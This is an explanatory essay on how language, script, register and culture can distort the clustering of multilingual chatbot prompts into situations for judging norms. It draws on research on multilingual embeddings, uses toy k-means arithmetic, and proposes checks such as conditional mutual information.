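# Language and culture as confounds when clustering multilingual chatbot prompts

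## Grouping chatbot prompts into situations, and what language can distort

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language, and a prompt is a message that a user sends to it. A popular chatbot receives millions of prompts a day, so the people who decide how it should answer cannot judge every one. They judge a limited number and extend each judgment to other prompts that present the same situation. A situation is whatever is going on in a prompt that affects how one should answer, including who is involved, their relationships to one another, what the user asks and what is at stake. A norm is a judgment, shared within a group, of what is fitting to do in a situation.

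Courts extend judgments in a similar way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares judges with AI models, adopts an old definition of precedent as an earlier case that can serve "as an example or rule for subsequent cases". A judge looks for the pattern in past decisions and applies it to the new case. When several patterns fit equally well, she chooses among them for reasons such as justice or policy.

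*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stock of precedents for chatbots. For legal advice, the researchers gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum, and asked 20 legal experts which style of reply suited them, such as a refusal, a general answer or a follow-up question. The experts also named the facts that affected their choice. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data, these included the states where the company operates, the kind of data and whether minors play the games. None of these facts concerned how the owner phrased the question. The same approach can be used to test whether a fact belongs to a situation, by asking if changing it would change which answer is appropriate.

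*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a method for deciding new cases by precedent. Software fetches the past cases whose texts it rates as most similar to the new one, a person or a language model marks each as "precedent" or "doesn't apply", and the marked precedents determine the decision. On content moderation and toxicity rating, this produced more accurate decisions than written guidelines did in four of five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and by 20.8 to 32.9 when language models did. The marking step can remove irrelevant cases, but it cannot recover relevant ones that the search missed. Sorting prompts into fixed groups increases the dependence on software, because the groups determine which cases share a rule and whose judgments are compared. A researcher comparing Korean judgments with Mexican ones will naturally draw both from the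 same group.

### How software forms the groups

The usual method begins with an encoder, a model that turns each prompt into an embedding, which is a list of typically several hundred numbers. Texts that the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. Closeness can be measured by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when the directions are the same.

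Clustering then groups the embeddings by closeness, without predefined labels. The common method is k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the program places k provisional centres among the embeddings. It assigns every prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the prompts assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum, over all prompts, of ‖x − m‖², where x is the prompt's embedding and m is the centre of its cluster. Finally, a person or a language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title for it. Clio, the system Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used to study conversations with the chatbot Claude, includes this step.

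This procedure does not distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Medium Is Not the Message* with two kinds of American political text, senators' posts on Twitter and summaries of congressional bills. K-means produced some clusters dominated by one source, because systematic differences between the sources affected the distances between texts more than subject matter did. Source was a confound here, meaning a feature that distorts the conclusion because it drives the grouping or is mixed up with the feature of interest. Fan and colleagues treat language as another confound and note that it may also stand in for topic or geography.

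Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for language and one for situation. The language number is 0 for English and 2 for Korean. The situation number is 0 for refusing someone a loan and 1 for asking a friend to repay one. One prompt of each combination gives four points, which an analyst uses k-means to split into two clusters. Grouping by language puts every point 0.5 from its cluster's centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Grouping by situation puts every point 1 from its centre, so the sum is 4. K-means can get stuck on the grouping by situation from an unlucky start, but analysts normally run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest sum, which here is the grouping by language.

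The problem may not be visible in the cluster titles. A model that reads only the Korean cluster could well call it "Korean etiquette about money", and a reader of the list would then mistake a boundary between languages for a boundary between social problems.

### Situation, linguistic form and culture

Consider a user who wants to know how to refuse an older relative who has asked to borrow money. The prompt might arrive in any of these versions:

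| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| English | An older relative has asked to borrow money from me. How do I say no? |
| Spanish | Un familiar mayor me ha pedido dinero prestado. ¿Cómo le digo que no? |
| Korean | 친척 어른이 돈을 빌려 달라고 하시는데 어떻게 거절하면 좋을까요? |
| Hindi, Devanagari | एक बड़े रिश्तेदार मुझसे पैसे उधार माँग रहे हैं। मैं उन्हें मना कैसे करूँ? |
| Hindi, Latin letters | ek bade rishtedaar mujhse paise udhaar maang rahe hain, main unhe mana kaise karun? |

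All five describe the same situation, as far as the stated facts go. They differ in linguistic form, which covers language, script (the writing system, such as Devanagari or Latin) and register (the level and style of speech, such as formal, intimate, bureaucratic or slang).

The two Hindi versions have the same words and grammar and differ only in script. The last version looks like English if you go by the alphabet alone, but Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Invisible Gap* that Hindi in Latin letters keeps the vocabulary, grammar and register of Hindi. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that 702 of the 860 in Hindi were in Latin letters.

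Script alone can change how a model handles a message. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into six South Asian languages, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and asked five language models to sort them by urgency. The clinical content was the same, yet the models' average score was 5.4 points lower on the versions in Latin letters. Sharma and colleagues found a narrower result for embeddings when they measured how similar one model's romanised answers were to their English originals. The similarity correlated at 0.805 with the share of English words left in the answer. Some of the answers were plain English copies, which must have raised the correlation, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about romanised text. It does suggest that a Hindi speaker who types "loan" where another types "udhaar" could move a prompt closer to the English ones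 without changing the situation it describes.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines culture as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group, and describes language as a noisy proxy for it. People who share a language can differ in culture. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) note that a health question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who largely share a language but differ in their beliefs about health, clinical norms and resources. Conversely, people in one country can use many languages. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found 65 languages in 37,845 conversations, with English accounting for 60.7%, Persian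 for 11.3% and Chinese for 5.7%. The users had opted in to a research dataset, so these shares may not hold for Australians at large. Country is also a rough guide to culture, since a prompt in Persian from Sydney could come from a recent arrival or from someone who has lived there for forty years.

Situation, form and culture are nonetheless correlated, which makes the work difficult. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) lists four respects in which cultures vary: linguistic form and style, common ground (the shared knowledge from which people reason), aboutness (what people care to convey) and values. It illustrates the link between style and society with Japanese, whose levels of formality reflect social hierarchy. Similarly, in the table, the Korean verb carries an honorific marker for the relative, and both Hindi versions use the plural of respect. The English and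 Spanish versions have only an adjective for the relative's age. The deference the user owes this person may well affect which answer is fitting, so it belongs to the situation, but the Korean and Hindi versions express it through grammar.

People also ask about different things in different languages. Tamkin and colleagues found that elder care came up more often in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others. A cluster full of Japanese prompts might therefore reflect the encoder's sensitivity to Japanese or a real difference in what Japanese speakers need help with, and we can't determine which by counting the languages in the cluster.

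According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), the language of a query affects the cultural context a model uses in its answer. A model that titles clusters or drafts norms for them could likewise add cultural context that no user mentioned.

### False splits and false merges

A false split places prompts about one situation in different clusters. If the five versions above land in five clusters, a judgment about the English prompt won't be applied to the Hindi ones. The split also hides the fact that people in different places face the same problem. If norm-setters write one rule for the Korean cluster and another for the Spanish cluster, a reader may conclude that the two cultures disagree, even though nobody asked Korean and Spanish speakers about the same case.

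Some embeddings can place two sentences closer together when they share a language than when they share a meaning. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared sentences in 18 languages, each with its translation and with a sentence of different meaning in its own language. The sentence with the different meaning was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. These embeddings came from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model that the researchers used without further training. An encoder built for multilingual text could do considerably better.

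In the loan example, a false split could hide advice that applies to all five versions. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* used video recordings of everyday requests in eight cultures on five continents, and found that people who declined to help normally gave a reason. The requests were tiny, such as passing a utensil, so the finding may not extend to loans. If it does, "give a reason" is sound advice in all five versions, and norm-setters with five clusters would have to work it out five times.

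A false merge puts prompts in the same cluster even though their situations differ in a way that matters to the answer. Some false merges have nothing to do with culture. For example, a user whose relative needs money for surgery and a user whose relative wants money to gamble need different advice in any language.

Culture produces harder cases. Esiaka, Adams and Osei-tutu (2020), in *Dilemma Tales as African Knowledge Practice*, asked people to advise Alex, a 45-year-old professional with three requests for money: from retired parents for house repairs, from a spouse for a loan repayment and from a child for university fees. Ghanaian participants gave the parents more priority over the spouse than European Americans did. African Americans tended toward the Ghanaian pattern, so two groups within one country differed. Participants advised on how to divide help rather than how to refuse it,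 and the Ghanaians all came from one university community in Accra. Still, the result makes it plausible that a brief, friendly no would suit one user but strike another user's family as neglect of a duty, a difference that a single cluster with a single rule would hide.

Whether such a case counts as a false merge depends on whether a chatbot's answer should vary with culture, which is disputed. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States this question about medical answers. Anthropologists consistently favoured adapting the answer, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Some medical facts, such as how a drug works, hold everywhere. Family obligations involve far fewer such facts, so the case for adaptation looks stronger for the borrowing relative. Even there, a single cluster could suit the advice to give a reason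 but not the question of how much weight an elder's request deserves.

An obvious way to prevent false splits is to remove language information from the embeddings. This works in the toy case, where deleting the first number leaves k-means with only the situation to sort by. Real embeddings don't store language separately from content. Fan and colleagues warn that removing the part of an embedding that predicts a confound also changes the remaining content, to the extent that content and confound are correlated. Korean honorifics, for example, strongly indicate that a text is Korean, but they also show that this user owes this relative deference. A procedure that removes whatever identifies Korean may remove the deference too, and then group the prompt with one from a user who owes the relative no deference, replacing a false split with a false merge.

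Translating all prompts into one language carries a similar risk. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally grounded tasks, accuracy on English translations of the prompts was 36.40%, which the paper reports as 8.08% lower than on the originals. The suggested explanation is that translation weakens cultural cues, but the comparison alone does not confirm this.

The opposite fix, using more clusters, also has a drawback. In the toy case, two clusters sorted by language make both errors, since each cluster mixes refusals with requests for repayment and each situation is split across both clusters. An analyst who notices the mixture may ask for four clusters. K-means then gives one to each combination of language and situation. This removes the false merges but leaves the English and Korean refusals in separate clusters.

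## Why multilingual embeddings place prompts near others in the same language

The toy case assumed that language shifts an embedding more than the situation does. Whether this holds for a real encoder depends largely on its training, which usually has two stages.

Developers of multilingual embedding models first hide words in a very large body of multilingual text and train a model to predict them. A sentence's language is a strong clue to its missing words, so this training favours a model that keeps track of language. In *Bridging Language Gaps in Multilingual Embeddings via Contrastive Learning*, written for the embedding company Jina AI, Wang, Martens and C-G (2024) mapped such a model's embeddings of English sentences and their translations into German, Dutch, Chinese and Japanese. The sentences grouped by language, with German close to Dutch, and Japanese close to Chinese, with which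 it shares many characters. They attribute the grouping to surface similarities such as spelling, characters and common word orders.

A two-dimensional map can exaggerate such separation, but an older measurement points the same way. Gong, Chaudhary and colleagues (2021), in *LAWDR*, took 1,356 English and 1,295 French sentences from parallel documents and trained a simple classifier to tell the language from the embedding. It was right for 94.7% to 97.3% of test sentences, depending on the model, where guessing would give about half. They explained this by treating an embedding v as the sum of a language part and a meaning part at right angles to each other. The inner product of two embeddings, a common measure of similarity, then splits in the same way:

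⟨v₁, v₂⟩ = ⟨v₁ᴸ, v₂ᴸ⟩ + ⟨v₁ᴹ, v₂ᴹ⟩

Here L marks the language parts and M the meaning parts. The first term is large for any two sentences in the same language, whatever they are about. The percentages are out of date, because the models date from 2019 or earlier and had completed only the first stage of training, but the formula still usefully describes the fault.

### Training on pairs

The second stage, contrastive learning, uses pairs of texts with related meanings, such as a question and its answer or two paraphrases. The developers process many pairs at once, in a batch. For question i, the encoder's error is

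−log( exp S(qᵢ, aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(qᵢ, aⱼ) )

where S is the similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over all the answers in the batch. The error falls when the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones, which researchers call negatives. Training therefore moves the two members of a pair together and moves the negatives away.

The effect on the language signal depends on the languages of the pairs and of the negatives. In *LAReQA*, Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) tested this with one multilingual model and 80,000 English questions with answers. They machine-translated these so that the set covered 11 languages, then trained four versions of the model on different pairings. Each version had to find the answers to 1,190 questions, posed in each of the 11 languages, in a pool that mixed all 11. A score of 1 means every correct answer ranked above every wrong one.

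| Training pairs | Score, mixed-language pool | Score, pool in the question's language | Classifier accuracy, English or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.29 | 0.80 | 97.7% |
| Same-language pairs, several languages per batch | 0.23 | 0.85 | 99.2% |
| Same-language pairs, one language per batch | 0.52 | 0.86 | 87.5% |
| Question and answer in any two languages | 0.66 | 0.79 | 54.0% |

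Training on same-language question-answer pairs in mixed-language batches gave the worst score on the mixed-language pool because it rewarded a strong language signal. Roy and colleagues computed the error over groups of 64 pairs. With 11 languages in equal shares, about 57 of the 63 wrong answers to a Hindi question would be in another language, and a model can rule those out by language alone.

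Putting only one language in each training batch removes the reward for separating languages, because every candidate answer is in the question's language, but it doesn't penalize separation. Shifting all Hindi embeddings by the same amount leaves the distances between Hindi texts unchanged, and training never compares a Hindi text with an English one, so each language can keep its own region of the embedding space.

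Training on cross-language pairs does penalize a model for favouring answers in the question's language. The right answer to a Hindi question may be in Arabic while some of the wrong ones are in Hindi, so a model that favours Hindi answers makes more errors. The classifier could hardly tell English from Chinese in the version trained this way.

Translations allow a more direct method. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, started from an English encoder, the teacher T, and trained a multilingual encoder E to imitate it. For an English sentence s with translation t, the error is

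‖T(s) − E(s)‖² + ‖T(s) − E(t)‖²

Any offset between the languages raises this error directly, because E must place the translation where T places the original.

A modest number of translations can make a large difference to a model that has had only the first stage of training. In *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) trained one such model, XLM-RoBERTa, on up to 1,000 translated sentences per language pair. The share of queries that returned the right document in the top 100 results rose from 1.6% to 68.0% on a collection of translated web passages, but only from 1.0% to 13.7% on a Wikipedia collection. The same training did not help Nomic, an encoder already trained to align languages. Its share stayed at 88.6% on the web passages and fell from 82.6% to 79.9% on Wikipedia.

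The gap shrinks without closing for several reasons. The contrastive error depends on how much closer the right text is than the negatives, so once a translation is much closer than they are, moving it closer still gains very little. Cross-language pairs are also scarce. In the data for Wang and colleagues' encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, 97% of the pairs and triplets were each in a single language. Developers may also be unwilling to use more cross-language pairs, since in the experiment by Roy and colleagues, the version trained across languages had the lowest score of the four when all the candidates were in the question's language. Even that version found same-language answers slightly more easily than answers in other languages.

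The contribution of the cross-language pairs is less certain than this account suggests. Wang and colleagues report that the language groups nearly disappeared from their map after the second stage, although only 3% of the training data was cross-language. They also trained two versions of a smaller model, one without cross-language pairs and one with 20%. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for English and Arabic and from 0.61 to 0.69 for English and Turkish, but hardly changed for most other combinations. They took this as evidence that explicit cross-language training adds little, but their test can't show whether texts group by language.

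### Weak and strong alignment

Roy and colleagues distinguish two standards for encoders. Under weak alignment, the nearest text in another language is the most relevant text in that language. Under strong alignment, all relevant texts are closer than all irrelevant ones, regardless of language. If a prompt has a Korean translation, for example, weak alignment means that the translation is the nearest Korean text to the prompt, while strong alignment means that it is the nearest text in the whole multilingual pool.

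Most cross-language benchmarks of the time tested only weak alignment. A typical task is to find the translation of an English sentence among a set of French sentences. Because every candidate is French, the language gap adds about the same distance to each one and leaves the ranking unchanged. Results from such tests can be misleading. In the table above, the encoder trained on same-language pairs in mixed batches scored 0.85 on the pool in the question's language but only 0.23 on the mixed pool. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) describes the same combination in encoders trained on same-language pairs, which show a strong preference for the question's language while their weak alignment remains intact.

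The similarity ratings that Wang and colleagues used have this limitation too. Each English–Arabic item pairs an English sentence with an Arabic one, so a constant distance between the languages has little effect on which items rank as most similar. The 20% of cross-language pairs might have considerably reduced the grouping by language without changing the score.

The comparison by Lin and colleagues in the previous section tested for strong alignment. Clustering needs it because k-means runs on prompts in all the languages together.

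Grouping prompts by situation also takes more than matching translations, since two users who describe the same situation rarely write sentences that translate each other. Reimers and Gurevych found that LaBSE, an encoder trained on 6 billion translation pairs, was better than their best encoder at finding exact translations (93.5 against 88.6) but worse at rating how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages were (73.5 against 83.7). One of their examples pairs a German sentence giving the dates and city of the 2014 Youth Olympics with an English one saying that China hosted them. A translation finder should separate the two, but someone sorting prompts by situation would usually want such near-equivalents together. An encoder that does well on translations could therefore still separate two accounts of the same refused loan.

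### What k-means does with the gap

The toy case, with its coordinates doubled, shows how this affects clusters. Two situations lie at +1 and −1 on one axis and two languages at +2 and −2 on another, with equal numbers of prompts in the four combinations. A prompt is then 2 away from one in the same language about the other situation, and 4 away from its own translation. Prompts in the other language about the other situation are √20, or about 4.5, away, so the translation is still the nearest prompt in that language, and the alignment is weak but not strong.

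With k = 2, k-means again chooses language, because that split leaves a mean squared distance of 1² = 1 from the centres, against 2² = 4 for a split by situation. Training that moves the languages closer changes the comparison:

| Position of the languages | Left after a split by language | Left after a split by situation | Split that k-means prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 1 | 4 | Language |
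| +1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | Situation |

An encoder can therefore keep some language signal and still produce good clusters if the situations differ more than the languages do. This fails when the analyst asks for more clusters. With k = 4, the toy case's four single-language clusters return in all three rows, however close the languages are, because they leave zero distance within each cluster.

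Real prompts also vary within a situation. Suppose the languages are at ±0.5 and the prompts also differ on a third axis, such as whether the user wants advice or wording. If that difference is ±0.8, four clusters by situation and type of request leave a within-cluster variance of 0.5² = 0.25, while four by situation and language leave 0.8² = 0.64, so k-means splits by type of request. If the difference is only ±0.3, splitting by language leaves 0.09 instead of 0.64, which is less than 0.25, so k-means splits by language. A small language gap is therefore most likely to cause false splits when an analyst asks for hundreds of fine-grained clusters.

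The share of prompts in each language also affects how k-means splits them. If one language has only 5% of the prompts, the original language positions of ±2 leave a mean squared distance within clusters of 0.76 after a split by situation and 1 after a split by language. K-means with two clusters now splits by situation, even though the encoder is no better than before. A collection that is almost all English could therefore look well sorted, and the false splits would appear later, as other languages gained users or the analyst raised k.

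These examples use one axis for language and one for situation. In a real embedding, situations differ along many directions, and the comparison between splits depends on the total squared distance each one removes. The arithmetic doesn't determine the size of the language gap, which has to be measured.

### How large the gap is in recent encoders

Encoders released in 2025 differ widely in how well they find text in other languages. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested six encoders on mixed-language search. In Belebele, one of its collections, each passage exists in 14 languages, so each question has one correct passage in its own language and 13 in other languages. The table gives the share of those 13 that appeared in the top 20 results.

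| Encoder | English questions | Chinese | Vietnamese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma-300m | 0.922 | – | – | – |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 0.893 | 0.867 | 0.629 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.880 | – | – | – |
| bge-m3 | 0.864 | 0.813 | 0.828 | 0.764 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.798 | 0.195 | 0.551 | 0.482 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.421 | 0.611 |

Of three encoders from 2025, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding look close to strong alignment for English questions, while the Nemotron encoder missed a third of the passages in other languages. However, an encoder can do worse when the question isn't in English. The gte encoder found 89% of the other-language passages for English questions but 47% for Hindi ones. The comparison by question language didn't include EmbeddingGemma or Qwen3-Embedding, so an analyst with many Hindi prompts can't assume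 that their English scores carry over.

An encoder may miss a passage because of a language gap or because it handles the language poorly. Subtracting each language's average offset from its passages, as Jang and colleagues did, helps separate the two explanations. For Chinese questions, multilingual-e5-large's score rose from 0.195 to 0.802, so most of its failure came from the offset. EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding barely changed for English questions, which suggests that little average offset remained there.

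Texts that are not translations of each other may be harder to match across languages. Jang and colleagues also searched European Parliament speeches, using English debate titles as queries. The top 20 results from multilingual-e5-large included 30.2% of all relevant speeches, but only 9.5% of those in languages other than English. User prompts are more like these speeches than like translated passages, because each exists in only one language.

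These tests measure search rather than clustering. A search can rank translations correctly despite a small offset between languages, but k-means would separate prompts by that offset once k was high enough. The newest encoders tested date from 2025, so anyone adopting a 2026 encoder would need new measurements.

Embeddings of long texts in several languages can have a different bias. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, varied their order, and measured how similar the document's embedding was to that of each article alone. The first article generally had the most influence. English articles still had a strong influence in later positions, but German ones did not. The study used two encoders from 2024, mGTE and jina-embeddings-v3. Each article had at least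 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), far more than a typical prompt, so the result applies mainly to long conversations and prompts with pasted documents. If a user pastes a long English contract and adds a question in Korean, the embedding may reflect the contract much more than the question.

### Romanised text and very short prompts

Language models also separate text by script, even within one language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the same sentences through language models in native script and in an automatic romanisation. They identified the internal units that responded selectively to each version, and measured overlap as the number of units common to both versions divided by the number found in either. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and between romanised text and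 English it was near zero. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of units.

This suggests that Hindi in Latin letters may occupy a region separate from both Devanagari Hindi and English. That is compatible with the earlier finding that romanised answers become more similar to English as they contain more English words, because automatic romanisation changes the letters without adding English vocabulary.

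*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* is of limited use here because it examines models that generate text rather than encoders. It also selects units because they respond to particular languages, so low overlap among them is weak evidence about the units that represent meaning. *RomanLens* (2025) tested meaning more directly. It copied a model's internal state from a prompt translating Hindi into Italian to one translating Malayalam into Italian, then compared the resulting word predictions. The predictions were almost the same whether the Hindi was in native script or romanised. The two findings are compatible if romanised and native Hindi match on the situation axis of the toy case but differ on a script axis. K-means could then still separate them.

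The number of tokens is an obvious possible cause, because models often break Indian scripts into many small fragments, but the evidence is mixed. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a test of language models on Bangla dialects, Llama-3.1-8B needed about 1.25 tokens per character in native script and 0.40 in romanised text, yet the models did worse on the romanised version. Converting the romanised text back to Bangla script with fixed rules recovered almost none of the lost performance. The researchers conclude that romanisation destroys information, but the restored text still had errors in 14% to 21% of its characters, and a converter that used context might do better. Either way, rule-based conversion is unlikely to make romanised prompts cluster with native-script ones.

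The size of the effect also varies by language. On real messages to the maternal health service, Khullar and colleagues found that some models lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy on romanised Kannada and Telugu, and up to 24 on Nepali. When they held the clinical content constant, the gaps narrowed for Hindi and Punjabi but stayed large for Kannada and Telugu. They measured how accurately models sorted messages by urgency, not distances between embeddings, but the results suggest that a check on romanised Hindi may not hold for other romanised languages.

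Script could affect very short prompts more than long ones. A 50-word prompt gives an encoder many clues to the situation, whereas "udhaar?" and "उधार?" each give it a single word in a different alphabet. This argument rests on how encoders work, and there is little direct evidence for it. The nearest comparison is *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which used names on their own to study failures to match across scripts. Across 601 items, the extra tokens in the Hindi spelling correlated at only 0.122 with the benefit of switching to Latin letters. For the 112 names of native origin, the correlation was 0.077, too small to distinguish from chance. Fragmentation into extra tokens therefore explains little of the failure by itself, even when there is no surrounding sentence.

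### Code-mixed prompts

Many bilingual users mix languages within a message, as in "Loan ke liye mana kaise karun?", which uses an English noun in a romanised Hindi sentence to ask how to refuse a loan. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the queries of four English search benchmarks in a natural mixture of English and Chinese, and then of English and Japanese, leaving the documents unchanged. With the Chinese mixture, the average score of e5-large-v2, an encoder built mainly for English, fell by 11.9 points. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model lost 4.7 points and the largest lost 3.7, so using a much bigger model reduced the loss by only one point.

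The embeddings shifted as well. For e5-large-v2, the original and mixed queries formed two separate groups, even though each mixed query had the same meaning as its original. The groups overlapped much more for the smallest Qwen3 model, though not completely.

Zeng and colleagues also tested clustering. They took scientific documents with known subject categories and introduced a second language into 10% of the text. Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 scored 60.1 on the original documents, 58.5 with Spanish mixed in, 54.1 with Chinese and 53.1 with German. For e5-large-v2, Japanese lowered the score from 62.0 to 54.9. German lowered Arctic-Embed's score more than Chinese did, even though German uses the Latin alphabet, so a change of script can't be the whole explanation. Lower scores mean that the clusters matched the subjects less well, which could happen whether the documents regrouped by language or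 simply scattered.

Developers can train an encoder to handle code-mixing much as they train it to handle translation. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed text, describes contrastive training that moves the embedding of a single-language sentence closer to that of its mixed version. An encoder trained only on clean translations would have had no such examples.

### Register

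The evidence on register is much thinner. Gong and colleagues list text style among the non-semantic signals that earlier researchers found in language representations, but they did not measure it. Senators' tweets and bill summaries form separate clusters, which suggests that register may matter, but those texts also differ in length, purpose and author.

The way embedding models are trained gives some reason to expect style to affect the embeddings too. If a casual question usually comes with a casual answer, and the wrong answers in the batch are more formal, then style helps the model identify the right answer, as language does. The size of the effect would depend on the training pairs, which developers rarely balance by register as they might by language.

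Honorifics would be the most useful case to measure. In Korean, a user might quote a request for a loan as "돈 좀 빌려줘", which one would say to a close friend, or as "돈을 좀 빌려주실 수 있을까요?", which is polite and deferential. If an encoder places the two far apart, it may be responding to verb endings that any polite sentence would have, or it may have captured a difference in relationship that affects how one should refuse. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to vary the endings while stating the same relationship outright, and vary the relationship while keeping the endings fixed.

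New slang may be too rare in the training data for the encoder to connect it with its standard equivalent. Two prompts from teenagers about different problems could then be grouped together because neither resembles anything else. This is a conjecture, and as with honorifics, an analyst would need to test the particular encoder on prompts from the communities it is meant to serve.

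## Testing whether clusters follow language or situation

No single test can establish whether a set of clusters follows language or situation. An analyst would normally start with checks that need only the embeddings and some labels, then have bilingual readers review only what remains unclear.

### Counting the languages in each cluster

The first check is to divide each language's share of a cluster by its share of all prompts. A ratio of 1 means the language is as common in the cluster as in the whole sample. Tamkin and colleagues use this ratio to find clusters in which Spanish, Chinese or Japanese is unusually common.

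Overall language shares vary a lot between collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gathered about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them, and compared their languages with those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The table gives each language's share of turns, where a turn is one user message and its reply.

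| Collection | English | Chinese | Russian | French | Spanish | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

If an analyst assigned the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts to clusters at random, a typical cluster would still be 78% English, so a language's share of a cluster means little until it is compared with its share of the whole dataset. The ratio of the two shares is unreliable in small clusters. At the rate German appears in WildChat, a cluster of 50 prompts should contain less than one German prompt on average, so two are enough for a ratio of 3.

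The count is good at exposing gross failures. In *MultiTM*, Subramanya and Spanakis sorted answers to open-ended questions in seven languages, mostly about finance. BERTopic, a program that clusters embeddings and lists typical words for each cluster, put all the Polish documents in one cluster, although their content resembled that of the other documents. The researchers then formed the clusters from only the Dutch, German and English documents, which made up 94% of the collection. Their score for the influence of language on the clusters, where lower is better, fell from 5.10 to 1.68. However, the Polish documents ended up outside every cluster, which may account for part of the improvement. An analyst should therefore also count the unassigned prompts by language.

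### Holding the situation fixed

The earlier finding about elder care showed that a skewed cluster may come from the encoder or from real differences in what people ask about. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted WildChat conversations by type of use. Search was the main use in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, while dialogue made up about 7% of English conversations, notably more than in other languages. The sorting may have worked differently across languages, and WildChat's users were probably more technically confident than most.

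Mutual information makes it possible to separate the encoder's effect from real differences of this kind. It measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For cluster C and language L, it is

I(C; L) = Σ p(c, l) log₂ [ p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l)) ]

where p(c, l) is the share of prompts that are in cluster c and language l, and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is 0 when the cluster gives no clue to the language. With two equally common languages, it is 1 when the cluster reveals the language completely.

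Conditional mutual information asks the same question within each situation S:

I(C; L | S) = Σₛ p(s) Σ p(c, l | s) log₂ [ p(c, l | s) / (p(c | s) p(l | s)) ]

To compute the conditional mutual information between cluster and language given situation, the analyst measures the mutual information between cluster and language within each situation, then averages the results, weighting each situation by its share of prompts.

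Suppose that half of all prompts ask how to refuse a loan and half ask how to get a friend to repay one. Language A accounts for 80% of the refusals and language B for 80% of the repayment prompts. Clusters that match the situations perfectly are then split 80 to 20 by language, although each language has half of the prompts overall. Their mutual information with language is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.278 bits

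The association between cluster and language comes entirely from what people ask about. Every refusal is in the same cluster whatever its language, so among refusals the cluster gives no information about language. The same is true of the repayment prompts, so the measure conditional on situation is zero.

Other ways of grouping the same prompts give different results:

| Clusters | I(C; L) | I(C; L given S) | I(C; S) |
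|---|---|---|---|
| One per situation | 0.278 | 0 | 1 |
| One per language | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| One per combination of situation and language | 1 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Refusals in A with repayments in B, and the rest together | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth grouping, each cluster is exactly half A and half B, so the language count looks perfect even though the clusters completely separate the two languages within each situation. K-means is unlikely to produce exactly this arrangement, but it shows that a balanced language count is no more conclusive than a skewed one. The last grouping also scores zero on the conditional measure but is useless, so an analyst should also report I(C; S), which measures how much the clusters reveal about the situation.

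Estimates from a sample tend to be too high. If 100 prompts about one situation, half in each of two languages, fall into 11 clusters regardless of language, the estimate will average about 0.07 bits instead of zero. The analyst can allow for this by repeatedly shuffling the language labels among prompts about the same situation and recomputing the measure. If the original value is well above the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the clusters follow language.

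### Where the situation labels come from

The conditional measure requires a situation label for every prompt in the sample. The most dependable labels come from people who read both languages and use the same list of facts that would change the appropriate answer, such as who is asking for the money and what it is for. The labelers should not see the clusters before they finish.

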